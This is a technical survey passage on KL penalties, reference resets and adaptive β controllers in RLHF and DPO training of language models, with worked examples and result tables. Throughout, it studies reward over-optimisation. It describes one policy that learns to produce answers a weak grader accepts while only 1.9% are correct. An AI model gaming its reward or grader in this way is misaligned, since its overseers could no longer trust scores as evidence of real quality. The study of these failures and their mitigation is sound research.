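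With n preference pairs, χPO is guaranteed to fall short of any other policy by at most an amount of order √(C*/n), where C* is that policy's value of C. The bound also includes factors for the range of rewards and the number of candidate policies. For DPO, the guarantee depends on the largest C among all the policies the model could represent, which can be enormous. With enough pairs, χPO is therefore guaranteed to perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover others badly.

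The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded implicit rewards and a model that can represent the optimal policy. It also requires a β suited to C*, which nobody knows in advance. Choosing β without knowing C* gives a weaker bound, with C* in place of √C*. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no offline method can have this kind of guarantee when preferences may be circular.

χPO was tested on the Reddit summarisation task, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives final win rates against a fixed baseline, averaged over three seeds.

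| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference is within the noise at the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass. χPO degrades less with longer training and a smaller β, though at β = 0.05 it too had lost about eight points by the fourth pass.

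The comparison at equal β is not quite fair to DPO. When z is close to 1, a small change in log z changes φ(z) by twice as much, so χPO starts out like DPO with twice the β. Its policies also stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues report no comparison at equal divergence, so the results do not show how much of the gain comes from the shape of the penalty and how much from staying closer to the reference. Once both responses in a pair have become unlikely, z is near 0 and φ(z) is almost the same as log z, so χPO, like DPO, offers little direct protection against their probability shifting to unrated responses.

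### Forward and reverse KL

The reverse KL in the objective J penalises the policy only mildly for abandoning responses that the reference often produced, whereas the *forward KL*, KL(π_ref ‖ π), grows without limit as the policy's probability of producing them approaches zero. If the reference divides its solutions to a problem evenly between two approaches and the policy uses the first 99% of the time, the reverse KL is 0.64 nats and the forward KL is 1.61. At 99.99%, the reverse KL is still only 0.69, but the forward KL is 3.91.

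Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, measured both directions in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They rewarded correct final answers, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. Over-optimisation here means that the policy keeps improving on its training problems while its accuracy on new ones falls, which is closer to ordinary overfitting. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems began to fall, then resumed training from the best checkpoint with different values of β, using that checkpoint as the reference policy.

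With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline in accuracy. At β = 1, accuracy held steady but did not improve. After 100 further steps, a larger β had made the reverse KL far smaller but had reduced the forward KL much less. Huang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the policy was narrowing onto a few shortcuts that the reference model already used, which added little to the reverse KL, and was losing other methods that would have worked on new problems.

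Their remedy adds a correct response from the reference policy to each group of sampled responses, so that the policy keeps learning from solutions it might otherwise stop producing. They also changed the policy-update ratio to account for responses coming from two policies. From the same checkpoint, accuracy rose from 37.1% to 43.0% on the 2024 problems and from 15.2% to 18.1% on the 2025 problems. Sampling takes about 25% more compute. With the new ratio but no added responses, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, which suggests that the reference policy's responses kept training stable.

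### Estimating and clipping the penalty

Training programs estimate the KL divergence from samples, and the choice of estimate can change which divergence the penalty actually reduces. Write ρ for π_ref/π at a sampled token. GRPO's usual estimate is

ρ − log ρ − 1.

Averaged over the policy's tokens, the estimate ρ − 1 − log ρ equals the reverse KL exactly, where ρ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. But training follows the estimate's gradient, (1 − ρ) · ∇log π, and the average of that gradient over fresh samples from the policy is the gradient of the *forward* KL between the two next-token distributions. The estimate ½(log ρ)² does not average to the reverse KL, but its gradient, averaged over the same samples, is the gradient of the reverse KL.

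This complicates the explanation in *ARMOR*, because the main runs used the first estimate. In those runs, the penalty pulled each next-token distribution towards covering the reference's choices, but the forward KL still stayed high. One possible reason is that the penalty acts only in contexts that the policy generates. Once the policy no longer begins a line of reasoning, there are no samples on which the penalty could restore it. Runs with the second estimate showed the same delayed decline or stagnation, so the choice of estimate does not seem to have caused the failure.

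Programs often also clip log(π/π_ref) at some threshold τ in either direction, because a rare response can have an enormous log-ratio, which makes training unstable. Tang, Chen and He's bound on the sampling error contains the factor 1 + 2βτ, so at β = 0.1 a threshold of 100 gives a bound seven times as large as a threshold of 10. Using more prompts and more responses per prompt reduces the sampling error but not the error from clipping, because clipping changes the objective that the program optimises.

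Clipping the log-ratio stops the penalty from growing beyond the threshold, so the penalty can fail to keep the policy from exploiting an overrated response. In the example with the overrated response, an exact penalty with β = 0.25 keeps that response at a probability of 0.10, and the mean gold reward is 0.89. If the program clips the log-ratio at 3, the penalty on that response is at most 0.75, however likely the response becomes, while its proxy reward is 2. Its probability at the new optimum is 0.93, and the mean gold reward falls to 0.07. A threshold of 10 would have left the original optimum unchanged, since no log-ratio there comes near 10.

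### Training without a penalty

Some recent methods have dropped the KL term, including DAPO, the variant of GRPO on which Huang, Wu and colleagues based their runs. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a β of only 0.001. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the exact solution at that β multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by e^1000, so the penalty hardly restricts where training can end up. A very weak or absent penalty is easier to defend when a program checks the answers than when a fallible reward model scores them, because the policy has less error to exploit.

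Wang and colleagues argue for leaving the penalty out even with a learned reward. They accept that limiting divergence can be useful, but object that it also suppresses real improvements and restricts optimisation of the proxy without correcting it. They prefer to change the reward signal. Their method assumes that the true rewards for a prompt differ from the proxy rewards by at most δ in total. It then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap to the best policy under the same true rewards. A larger δ allows for more error in the proxy and spreads probability more evenly across responses. For three responses with proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, the solution assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0 at δ = 0.5, and 0.53, 0.43 and 0.03 at δ = 2.

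In practice, this becomes a bonus added to the rewards in GRPO. Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on dialogue prompts and used a separate reward model as the gold reward. Averaged over five seeds, the gold reward rose by 1.43 at its peak with the bonus, compared with 1.27 for GRPO alone and 1.20 for PPO.

The method still depends on the reference policy, though less visibly. As δ grows, its exact solution approaches a policy that gives every possible response equal probability, and most possible responses are gibberish. A KL-penalised policy instead returns to the reference as β grows. The practical version of the method avoids the uniform policy by adjusting only the rewards of responses that the policy has sampled. It also uses the KL divergence to set δ, so it relies less on the proxy as the policy moves away from its starting point. None of the runs in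 the main comparison had a KL penalty, so that comparison does not test the argument that a penalty would hold back real improvement.

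## Changing β or the reference policy during training

Most of the methods so far keep β and the reference policy fixed for the whole run. A run can also move the reference towards the current policy, or adjust β in response to measurements made during training. The usual aim is higher quality at a given KL divergence from the starting policy. The best evidence of such a gain comes from replacing the reference at intervals, but it covers only one task. Most rules that adjust β either choose a point on the same curve of quality against KL divergence or have not been compared at equal divergence.

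### What reference resets do in theory

A *reference reset* replaces the reference policy with the current policy. This sets the KL divergence in the objective to zero, so the policy can move further without being penalised for the distance it has already covered. Earlier work on reasoning models introduced resets because the KL term had grown large enough to outweigh the reward, according to Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

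If every round of training reaches its optimum, resets have the same effect as a smaller β. Write π_0 for the starting policy. By the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, the first round ends at a policy π_1 proportional to π_0 · exp(r/β). The second round uses π_1 as its reference, so it ends at a policy proportional to

π_1 · exp(r/β), which is proportional to π_0 · exp(2r/β).

Each further round adds another r/β to the exponent. After k rounds, which contain k − 1 resets, the policy is proportional to

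π_0 · exp(kr/β) = π_0 · exp( r/(β/k) ).

This is the optimum of a single run with coefficient β/k. In the earlier example with an overrated response, rounds at β = 1 give these results:

| Rounds | Equivalent β | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

A fixed penalty with β = 1 would keep the policy at the first row. Resets remove this limit, so someone still has to decide when to stop. In this idealised case, resets cannot improve the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, because every policy they reach is also the optimum for some fixed β.

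### Resets compared with a smaller β

Real training runs behave differently. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a variant of GRPO that does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labelled about 278,000 preference pairs. They trained the proxy reward model on those pairs.

One experiment with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model compared a run at β = 0.3, with a reset every 200 steps, to a run at a fixed β of 0.06. By the identity, the two should match after five rounds. At step 1,200 their proxy rewards were similar, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Step 1,200 is the end of the sixth round, when the equivalent β is 0.05 rather than 0.06. This difference matters little, because no fixed β matched resets on a plot of gold reward against KL divergence from the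 starting policy. Resets therefore improved the trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence in this experiment.

Lowering β each round did better than keeping it fixed but worse than resetting the reference policy. The schedule used β/i in round i and kept π_0 as the reference, so its optimum in each round was the same as with resets.

The exact solution narrows down the possible reasons. If the previous round ended exactly at its optimum, the objective for round i with resets is, apart from a constant,

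i · ( E[r] − (β/i) · KL(π ‖ π_0) ).

This is the schedule's objective multiplied by i. The multiplier scales the gradients, but Adam largely cancels this effect. The remaining difference must come mainly from rounds that end before reaching their optimum. A reset ties the next round to the policy that training found, whereas the schedule still ties it to the starting policy. Ackermann and colleagues likewise suggest that resets keep the policy near a region where the reward model is accurate.

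The gains were large for three of the four models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the gold reward model scored a policy's summary higher than the reference summary.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a fixed KL penalty | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |
| DPO | 45.9 | 68.0 | 48.5 | 71.6 |
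| DPO with resets | 45.5 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 73.4 |

For the Pythia models, β for the fixed penalty was tuned separately over four to six values, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation. Resets changed DPO's results by less than two points in either direction. A reset in DPO returns every preference margin to zero, which restores the gradient on pairs that had already saturated, but it adds no new responses or labels.

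Training with resets takes many more gradient steps than a standard run. Longer rounds between resets gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence, but Ackermann and colleagues settled on 200 steps per round because 400 required too much compute.

### Flat regions and a gradient penalty

They explain the higher gold reward by the shape of the objective. A maximum is *flat* if small changes to the model's parameters barely lower the expected proxy reward, and *sharp* if they lower it a lot. They argue that the proxy tends to be wrong at sharp maxima.

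For a simplified policy, a flat maximum limits how often two similar responses receive very different proxy rewards. Suppose the true reward is smooth, so that similar responses differ in true reward by at most D. Any similar pair whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than D, then reveals an error in the proxy. If such pairs make up a share p of the policy's samples, the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the true reward's by at least

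2 · ( σ(K) − σ(D) )² · p.

With K = 3, D = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.022. The bound shows that sharp differences imply an inaccurate proxy, but a proxy can also be wrong over a wide, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues warn that seeking flatness could encourage over-optimisation in that case. The proof also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, not text, and a reward for right-or-wrong mathematics answers is not smooth.

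Measurements during the reset runs fit the account. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. After the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness of the maximum and the proxy's loss on fresh samples all shrank. This would explain why rounds need to continue after the reward stops rising. It is still a correlation, since all three quantities could depend on how long the policy has had to settle.

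A more direct test is to penalise large gradients. Writing J for the expected proxy reward, Ackermann and colleagues maximise

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. To avoid second derivatives, they compute the gradient g₁ of the training loss, shift the parameters by εg₁, compute a second gradient g₂ on the same responses, and update the original parameters with

g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

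The difference g₂ − g₁ shows how fast the gradient changes along its own direction. In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to g₂. Computing the extra gradient raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate responses.

On AlpacaFarm, the penalty replaced the KL term. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the training pairs and also judged the final responses against reference answers. The table gives win rates for Qwen2.5 models trained with early stopping.

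| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Repeating the whole pipeline twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with new reward models, gives averages of 32.6% for the gradient penalty, 30.6% for resets and 30.4% for the plain KL penalty. The gradient penalty's lead is modest, and resets did not produce the large benefit they had on summarisation.

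The differences were wider on GSM8K, where a small language model graded the answers and could easily be made to accept wrong ones. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to produce answers that the grader scored highly, but only 1.9% of its answers were correct at the end of training. A KL penalty raised this to 55.5% and the gradient penalty to 67.8%. However, these runs used only one KL coefficient, 0.05, which was not tuned.

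The gradient penalty also reached its early-stopping point sooner than the KL penalty in all three AlpacaFarm repeats, once in 8.5 minutes instead of 41.1. It therefore seems to give better policies in less time. But these comparisons do not include KL divergence, so they do not show whether its policies are better at the same distance from the starting policy or whether it finds good policies that a KL penalty discourages.

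### An anchor between the starting and the recent policy

Resets move the reference in jumps, but it can also move continuously. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, propose dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), which penalises divergence from the starting policy π_0 and from the most recent policy π_t at the same time. Write κ for the share of the penalty that goes to π_0. The objective is

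E[A] − β · ( κ · KL(π ‖ π_0) + (1 − κ) · KL(π ‖ π_t) ),

where A is the *advantage*, a response's reward minus the average for its prompt. The two penalties combine into a single KL divergence from a mixed policy proportional to π_0^κ · π_t^(1−κ). The exact solution for one update is therefore proportional to

π_0^κ · π_t^(1−κ) · exp(A/β).

Apart from constants, each update multiplies the log-ratio of the policy to π_0 by 1 − κ and then adds r/β. Over many updates, the log-ratio converges to r/(κβ), which is the optimum of an ordinary run with coefficient κβ. At κ = 1 the method is the usual KL penalty, and at κ = 0 it performs a reset at every update, so the log-ratio grows without limit. He and colleagues used κ = 0.1 and β = 0.05 in their main experiments, which corresponds to a fixed β of 0.005. As with resets, exact optimisation leads to a policy that a smaller fixed β would also reach.

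The practical algorithm departs from this formula. It samples responses from π_t and trains on them as in supervised fine-tuning, giving each response the weight

(π_0/π_t)^κ · exp(A/β), capped at 20.

DAR first divides the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch. At β = 0.05, if the first factor is near 1, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap, while one equally far below average gets a weight of 0.05. DAR therefore comes close to imitating the better half of the policy's own samples, which may explain why its results barely changed with β.

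He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on three tasks and scored the responses with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each policy's best checkpoint with the starting model, and averaged the win rates over three seeds.

| Task | PPO | RLOO | GRPO | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 72.9% | 77.6% | 83.0% | 98.3% |
| Helpfulness | 80.6% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 93.2% |
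| Harmlessness | 82.9% | 85.0% | 85.5% | 85.8% |

The lead is large on summarisation and within the noise on harmlessness. The search over GRPO's coefficient included 0.005 and 0.001, so a weak anchor alone does not explain the gains. The starting policy still mattered, because at κ = 0 the responses became needlessly long and 8% of them had no end marker.

DAR's reported frontier of reward against KL divergence is less convincing than these win rates. For DAR, the horizontal axis shows the weighted sum of the two divergences, with only a tenth of the weight on the divergence from π_0. A policy 30 nats from π_0 and 0.5 nats from its recent version would appear at about 3.5 nats. The vertical axis shows the score from the model that supplied the training reward, so the plot could not reveal over-optimisation. The results support DAR as an effective training method but do not establish that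 it gives higher quality at the same KL divergence from π_0.

### Controllers that aim at a KL target

A different approach keeps the reference fixed and adjusts β until the policy reaches a chosen divergence. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used such a controller with PPO because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. At each update the controller computes the relative error

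e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the policy has moved too far, β rises, and if it has moved too little, β falls. The limits keep each change within 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates.

Such a controller finds the β that corresponds to a given KL budget. It does not improve the trade-off, because a given β has the same regularised optimum whether a person or a controller chose it. The benefit is reliability, but someone still has to choose a sensible KL target.

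Adjusting β too slowly can also cause problems. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) ran PPO with an adaptive controller that started at β = 0.05. Partway through training, the reward began to fall because the policy had moved far from the reference policy and the KL term dominated the reward. Without the controller, PPO reached a higher reward at a much larger divergence.

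More recent controllers react faster. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) multiplies β by 1.5 when the divergence is more than 20% above its target and divides β by 1.5 when it is more than 20% below. It keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15, a range β can cross in five updates. *expo* (2026) responds to accuracy instead of divergence. It lowers the KL coefficient in GRPO on batches where the model's accuracy is low and raises it where accuracy is high, so the penalty is weakest where the policy has most to learn.

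### Adapting β in DPO

In DPO, β affects both the size of an update and the margin at which it fades, so it is less obvious which way a controller should turn it. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, found that a smaller β worked better when the two responses in each pair were similar in quality, and a larger one when they were far apart. Their rule sets β for each batch:

β = β₀ · ( 1 + c · (M − M₀) ).

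Here β₀ is the usual coefficient, M is the batch's average margin multiplied by β₀, M₀ is a running average of M over earlier batches, and c sets the sensitivity. With β₀ = 0.1, c = 0.6 and M 0.5 above M₀, β becomes 0.13. A separate filter drops a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs with unusual margins.

Wu and colleagues intend the smaller β to allow larger updates on pairs with small margins. The gradient formula implies that lowering β instead shrinks a single step's gradient as long as β times the margin is below about 1.28. AdamW does not cancel this effect, because it rescales gradients by an average over many batches, while β changes from one batch to the next. In much of a typical run, the rule therefore gives less weight to the batches it was meant to emphasise.

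The gains from the rule alone were small. These are win rates on dialogue prompts, with GPT-4 comparing the responses of Pythia models with the chosen responses in the dataset:

| Method | 410M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed β = 0.1 | 26.2% | 42.8% | 51.5% |
| Changing β only | 27.2% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| Changing β and filtering pairs | 30.2% | 48.7% | 57.1% |

On a mixture in which 40% of the pairs had large quality gaps, setting β separately for each pair cut the win rate from 29.2% to 16.8%, while the batch-level rule raised it to 34.9%. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces ε-DPO, which also chooses β for each pair but then uses the batch average as the starting value for the next step.

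A later comparison in *LSC-DPO* did not reproduce the benefit of β-DPO. β-DPO had a lower length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than plain DPO for both Llama 3 8B (16.6% against 19.2%) and Qwen3-8B (16.4% against 17.2%). ε-DPO did slightly better than DPO on the Llama model and 2.2 percentage points better on the Qwen model.

The method that *LSC-DPO* proposes keeps the loss from saturating. After each batch with average margin Δ, it multiplies β by

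exp( −η(βΔ − z) ),

where z is a target for βΔ and η is the adjustment rate. As the margin grows, β falls roughly as z/Δ. This method scored 22.7% on Llama 3 8B and 22.1% on Qwen3-8B. On the Llama model, three preset schedules for β scored between 19.1% and 20.3%, so responding to the margin helped more than changing β on a timetable. But a loss that never saturates also never slows the growth of the margin, and a long run could drift far from the reference. Win rates at the end of training cannot distinguish a better trade-off from a larger movement.

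DualLoop-DPO, Chai's controller, reacts to uncertainty in the opposite direction from β-DPO. Its fast loop raises β on batches where the model is unsure:

β = β_base · (1 + 4H),

where H measures the entropy of the batch. Its slow loop adjusts the baseline using a running average of the KL divergence:

new β_base = β_base · exp( 0.01 · (KL − target)/target ).

The slow loop could have little effect in Chai's 120-step runs. If the divergence were twice its target at every step, β_base would grow by 1% per step, reaching about 3.3 times its starting value by the end of the run. The fast loop, by contrast, can multiply β by five in a single batch when H = 1.

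On 200 UltraFeedback prompts, two language-model judges preferred DualLoop-DPO to DPO with a fixed β of 0.2 in 86.3% of comparisons. That β was the best of the three tested but also the largest, so a fixed β of 0.3 or 0.4 might have done better. Win rates against the starting model also make the result harder to believe. DualLoop-DPO beat that model 87% of the time, and the fixed β beat it 92% of the time with one judge and 84% with the other, though on only 50 prompts. Under Bradley–Terry, two policies with such similar win rates against the same model should each win about half of their comparisons with each other.

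The judges also disagreed about how often DualLoop-DPO beat β-DPO, which was 91.3% of the time according to GPT-4o mini and 63.8% according to Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a safety test, DualLoop-DPO did better than the other DPO versions but won only 30.5% of comparisons with the starting model. Chai does not report quality at matched KL divergences, so even a real gain could come from faster learning in a short run.

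### Why the order of β values matters

In the exact theory, only the last β matters if training reaches the final optimum. Pollanen tested whether this holds for short DPO runs. One set of Mistral-7B runs trained at β = 0.01 for 200 steps, and another trained at β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for 200 more. The table gives average scores over five seeds, where a positive score means the model favours the correct answers.

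| Test | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 |

Pollanen concludes that exposure to a larger β does damage that lowering β later cannot undo, and advises against starting with a high β and then lowering it. The two-stage runs had twice as many steps, so the experiment does not isolate that cause. A run of 400 steps at β = 0.01 would have shown how much of the decline comes from longer training alone. The tests are also tiny, with three questions on logic, four on format and two on false claims. A paired t-test on the logic scores gives p = 0.03, while a rank test gives 0.06, the lowest possible with five seeds.

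Lowering β partway through a DPO run also restarts learning on preference pairs that had nearly saturated. The second stage may therefore have moved the policy further from the reference instead of letting it stabilise.

The order of β values can also help, as it did in Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation runs, where β fell during training. Those runs sampled new responses throughout and had a separate reward model, whereas Pollanen's DPO runs reused fixed pairs. In both cases, the final β alone does not determine which policy a finite run produces. A fair test therefore compares the schedule with a fixed-β run of the same length and measures quality at the same KL divergence from the starting policy.
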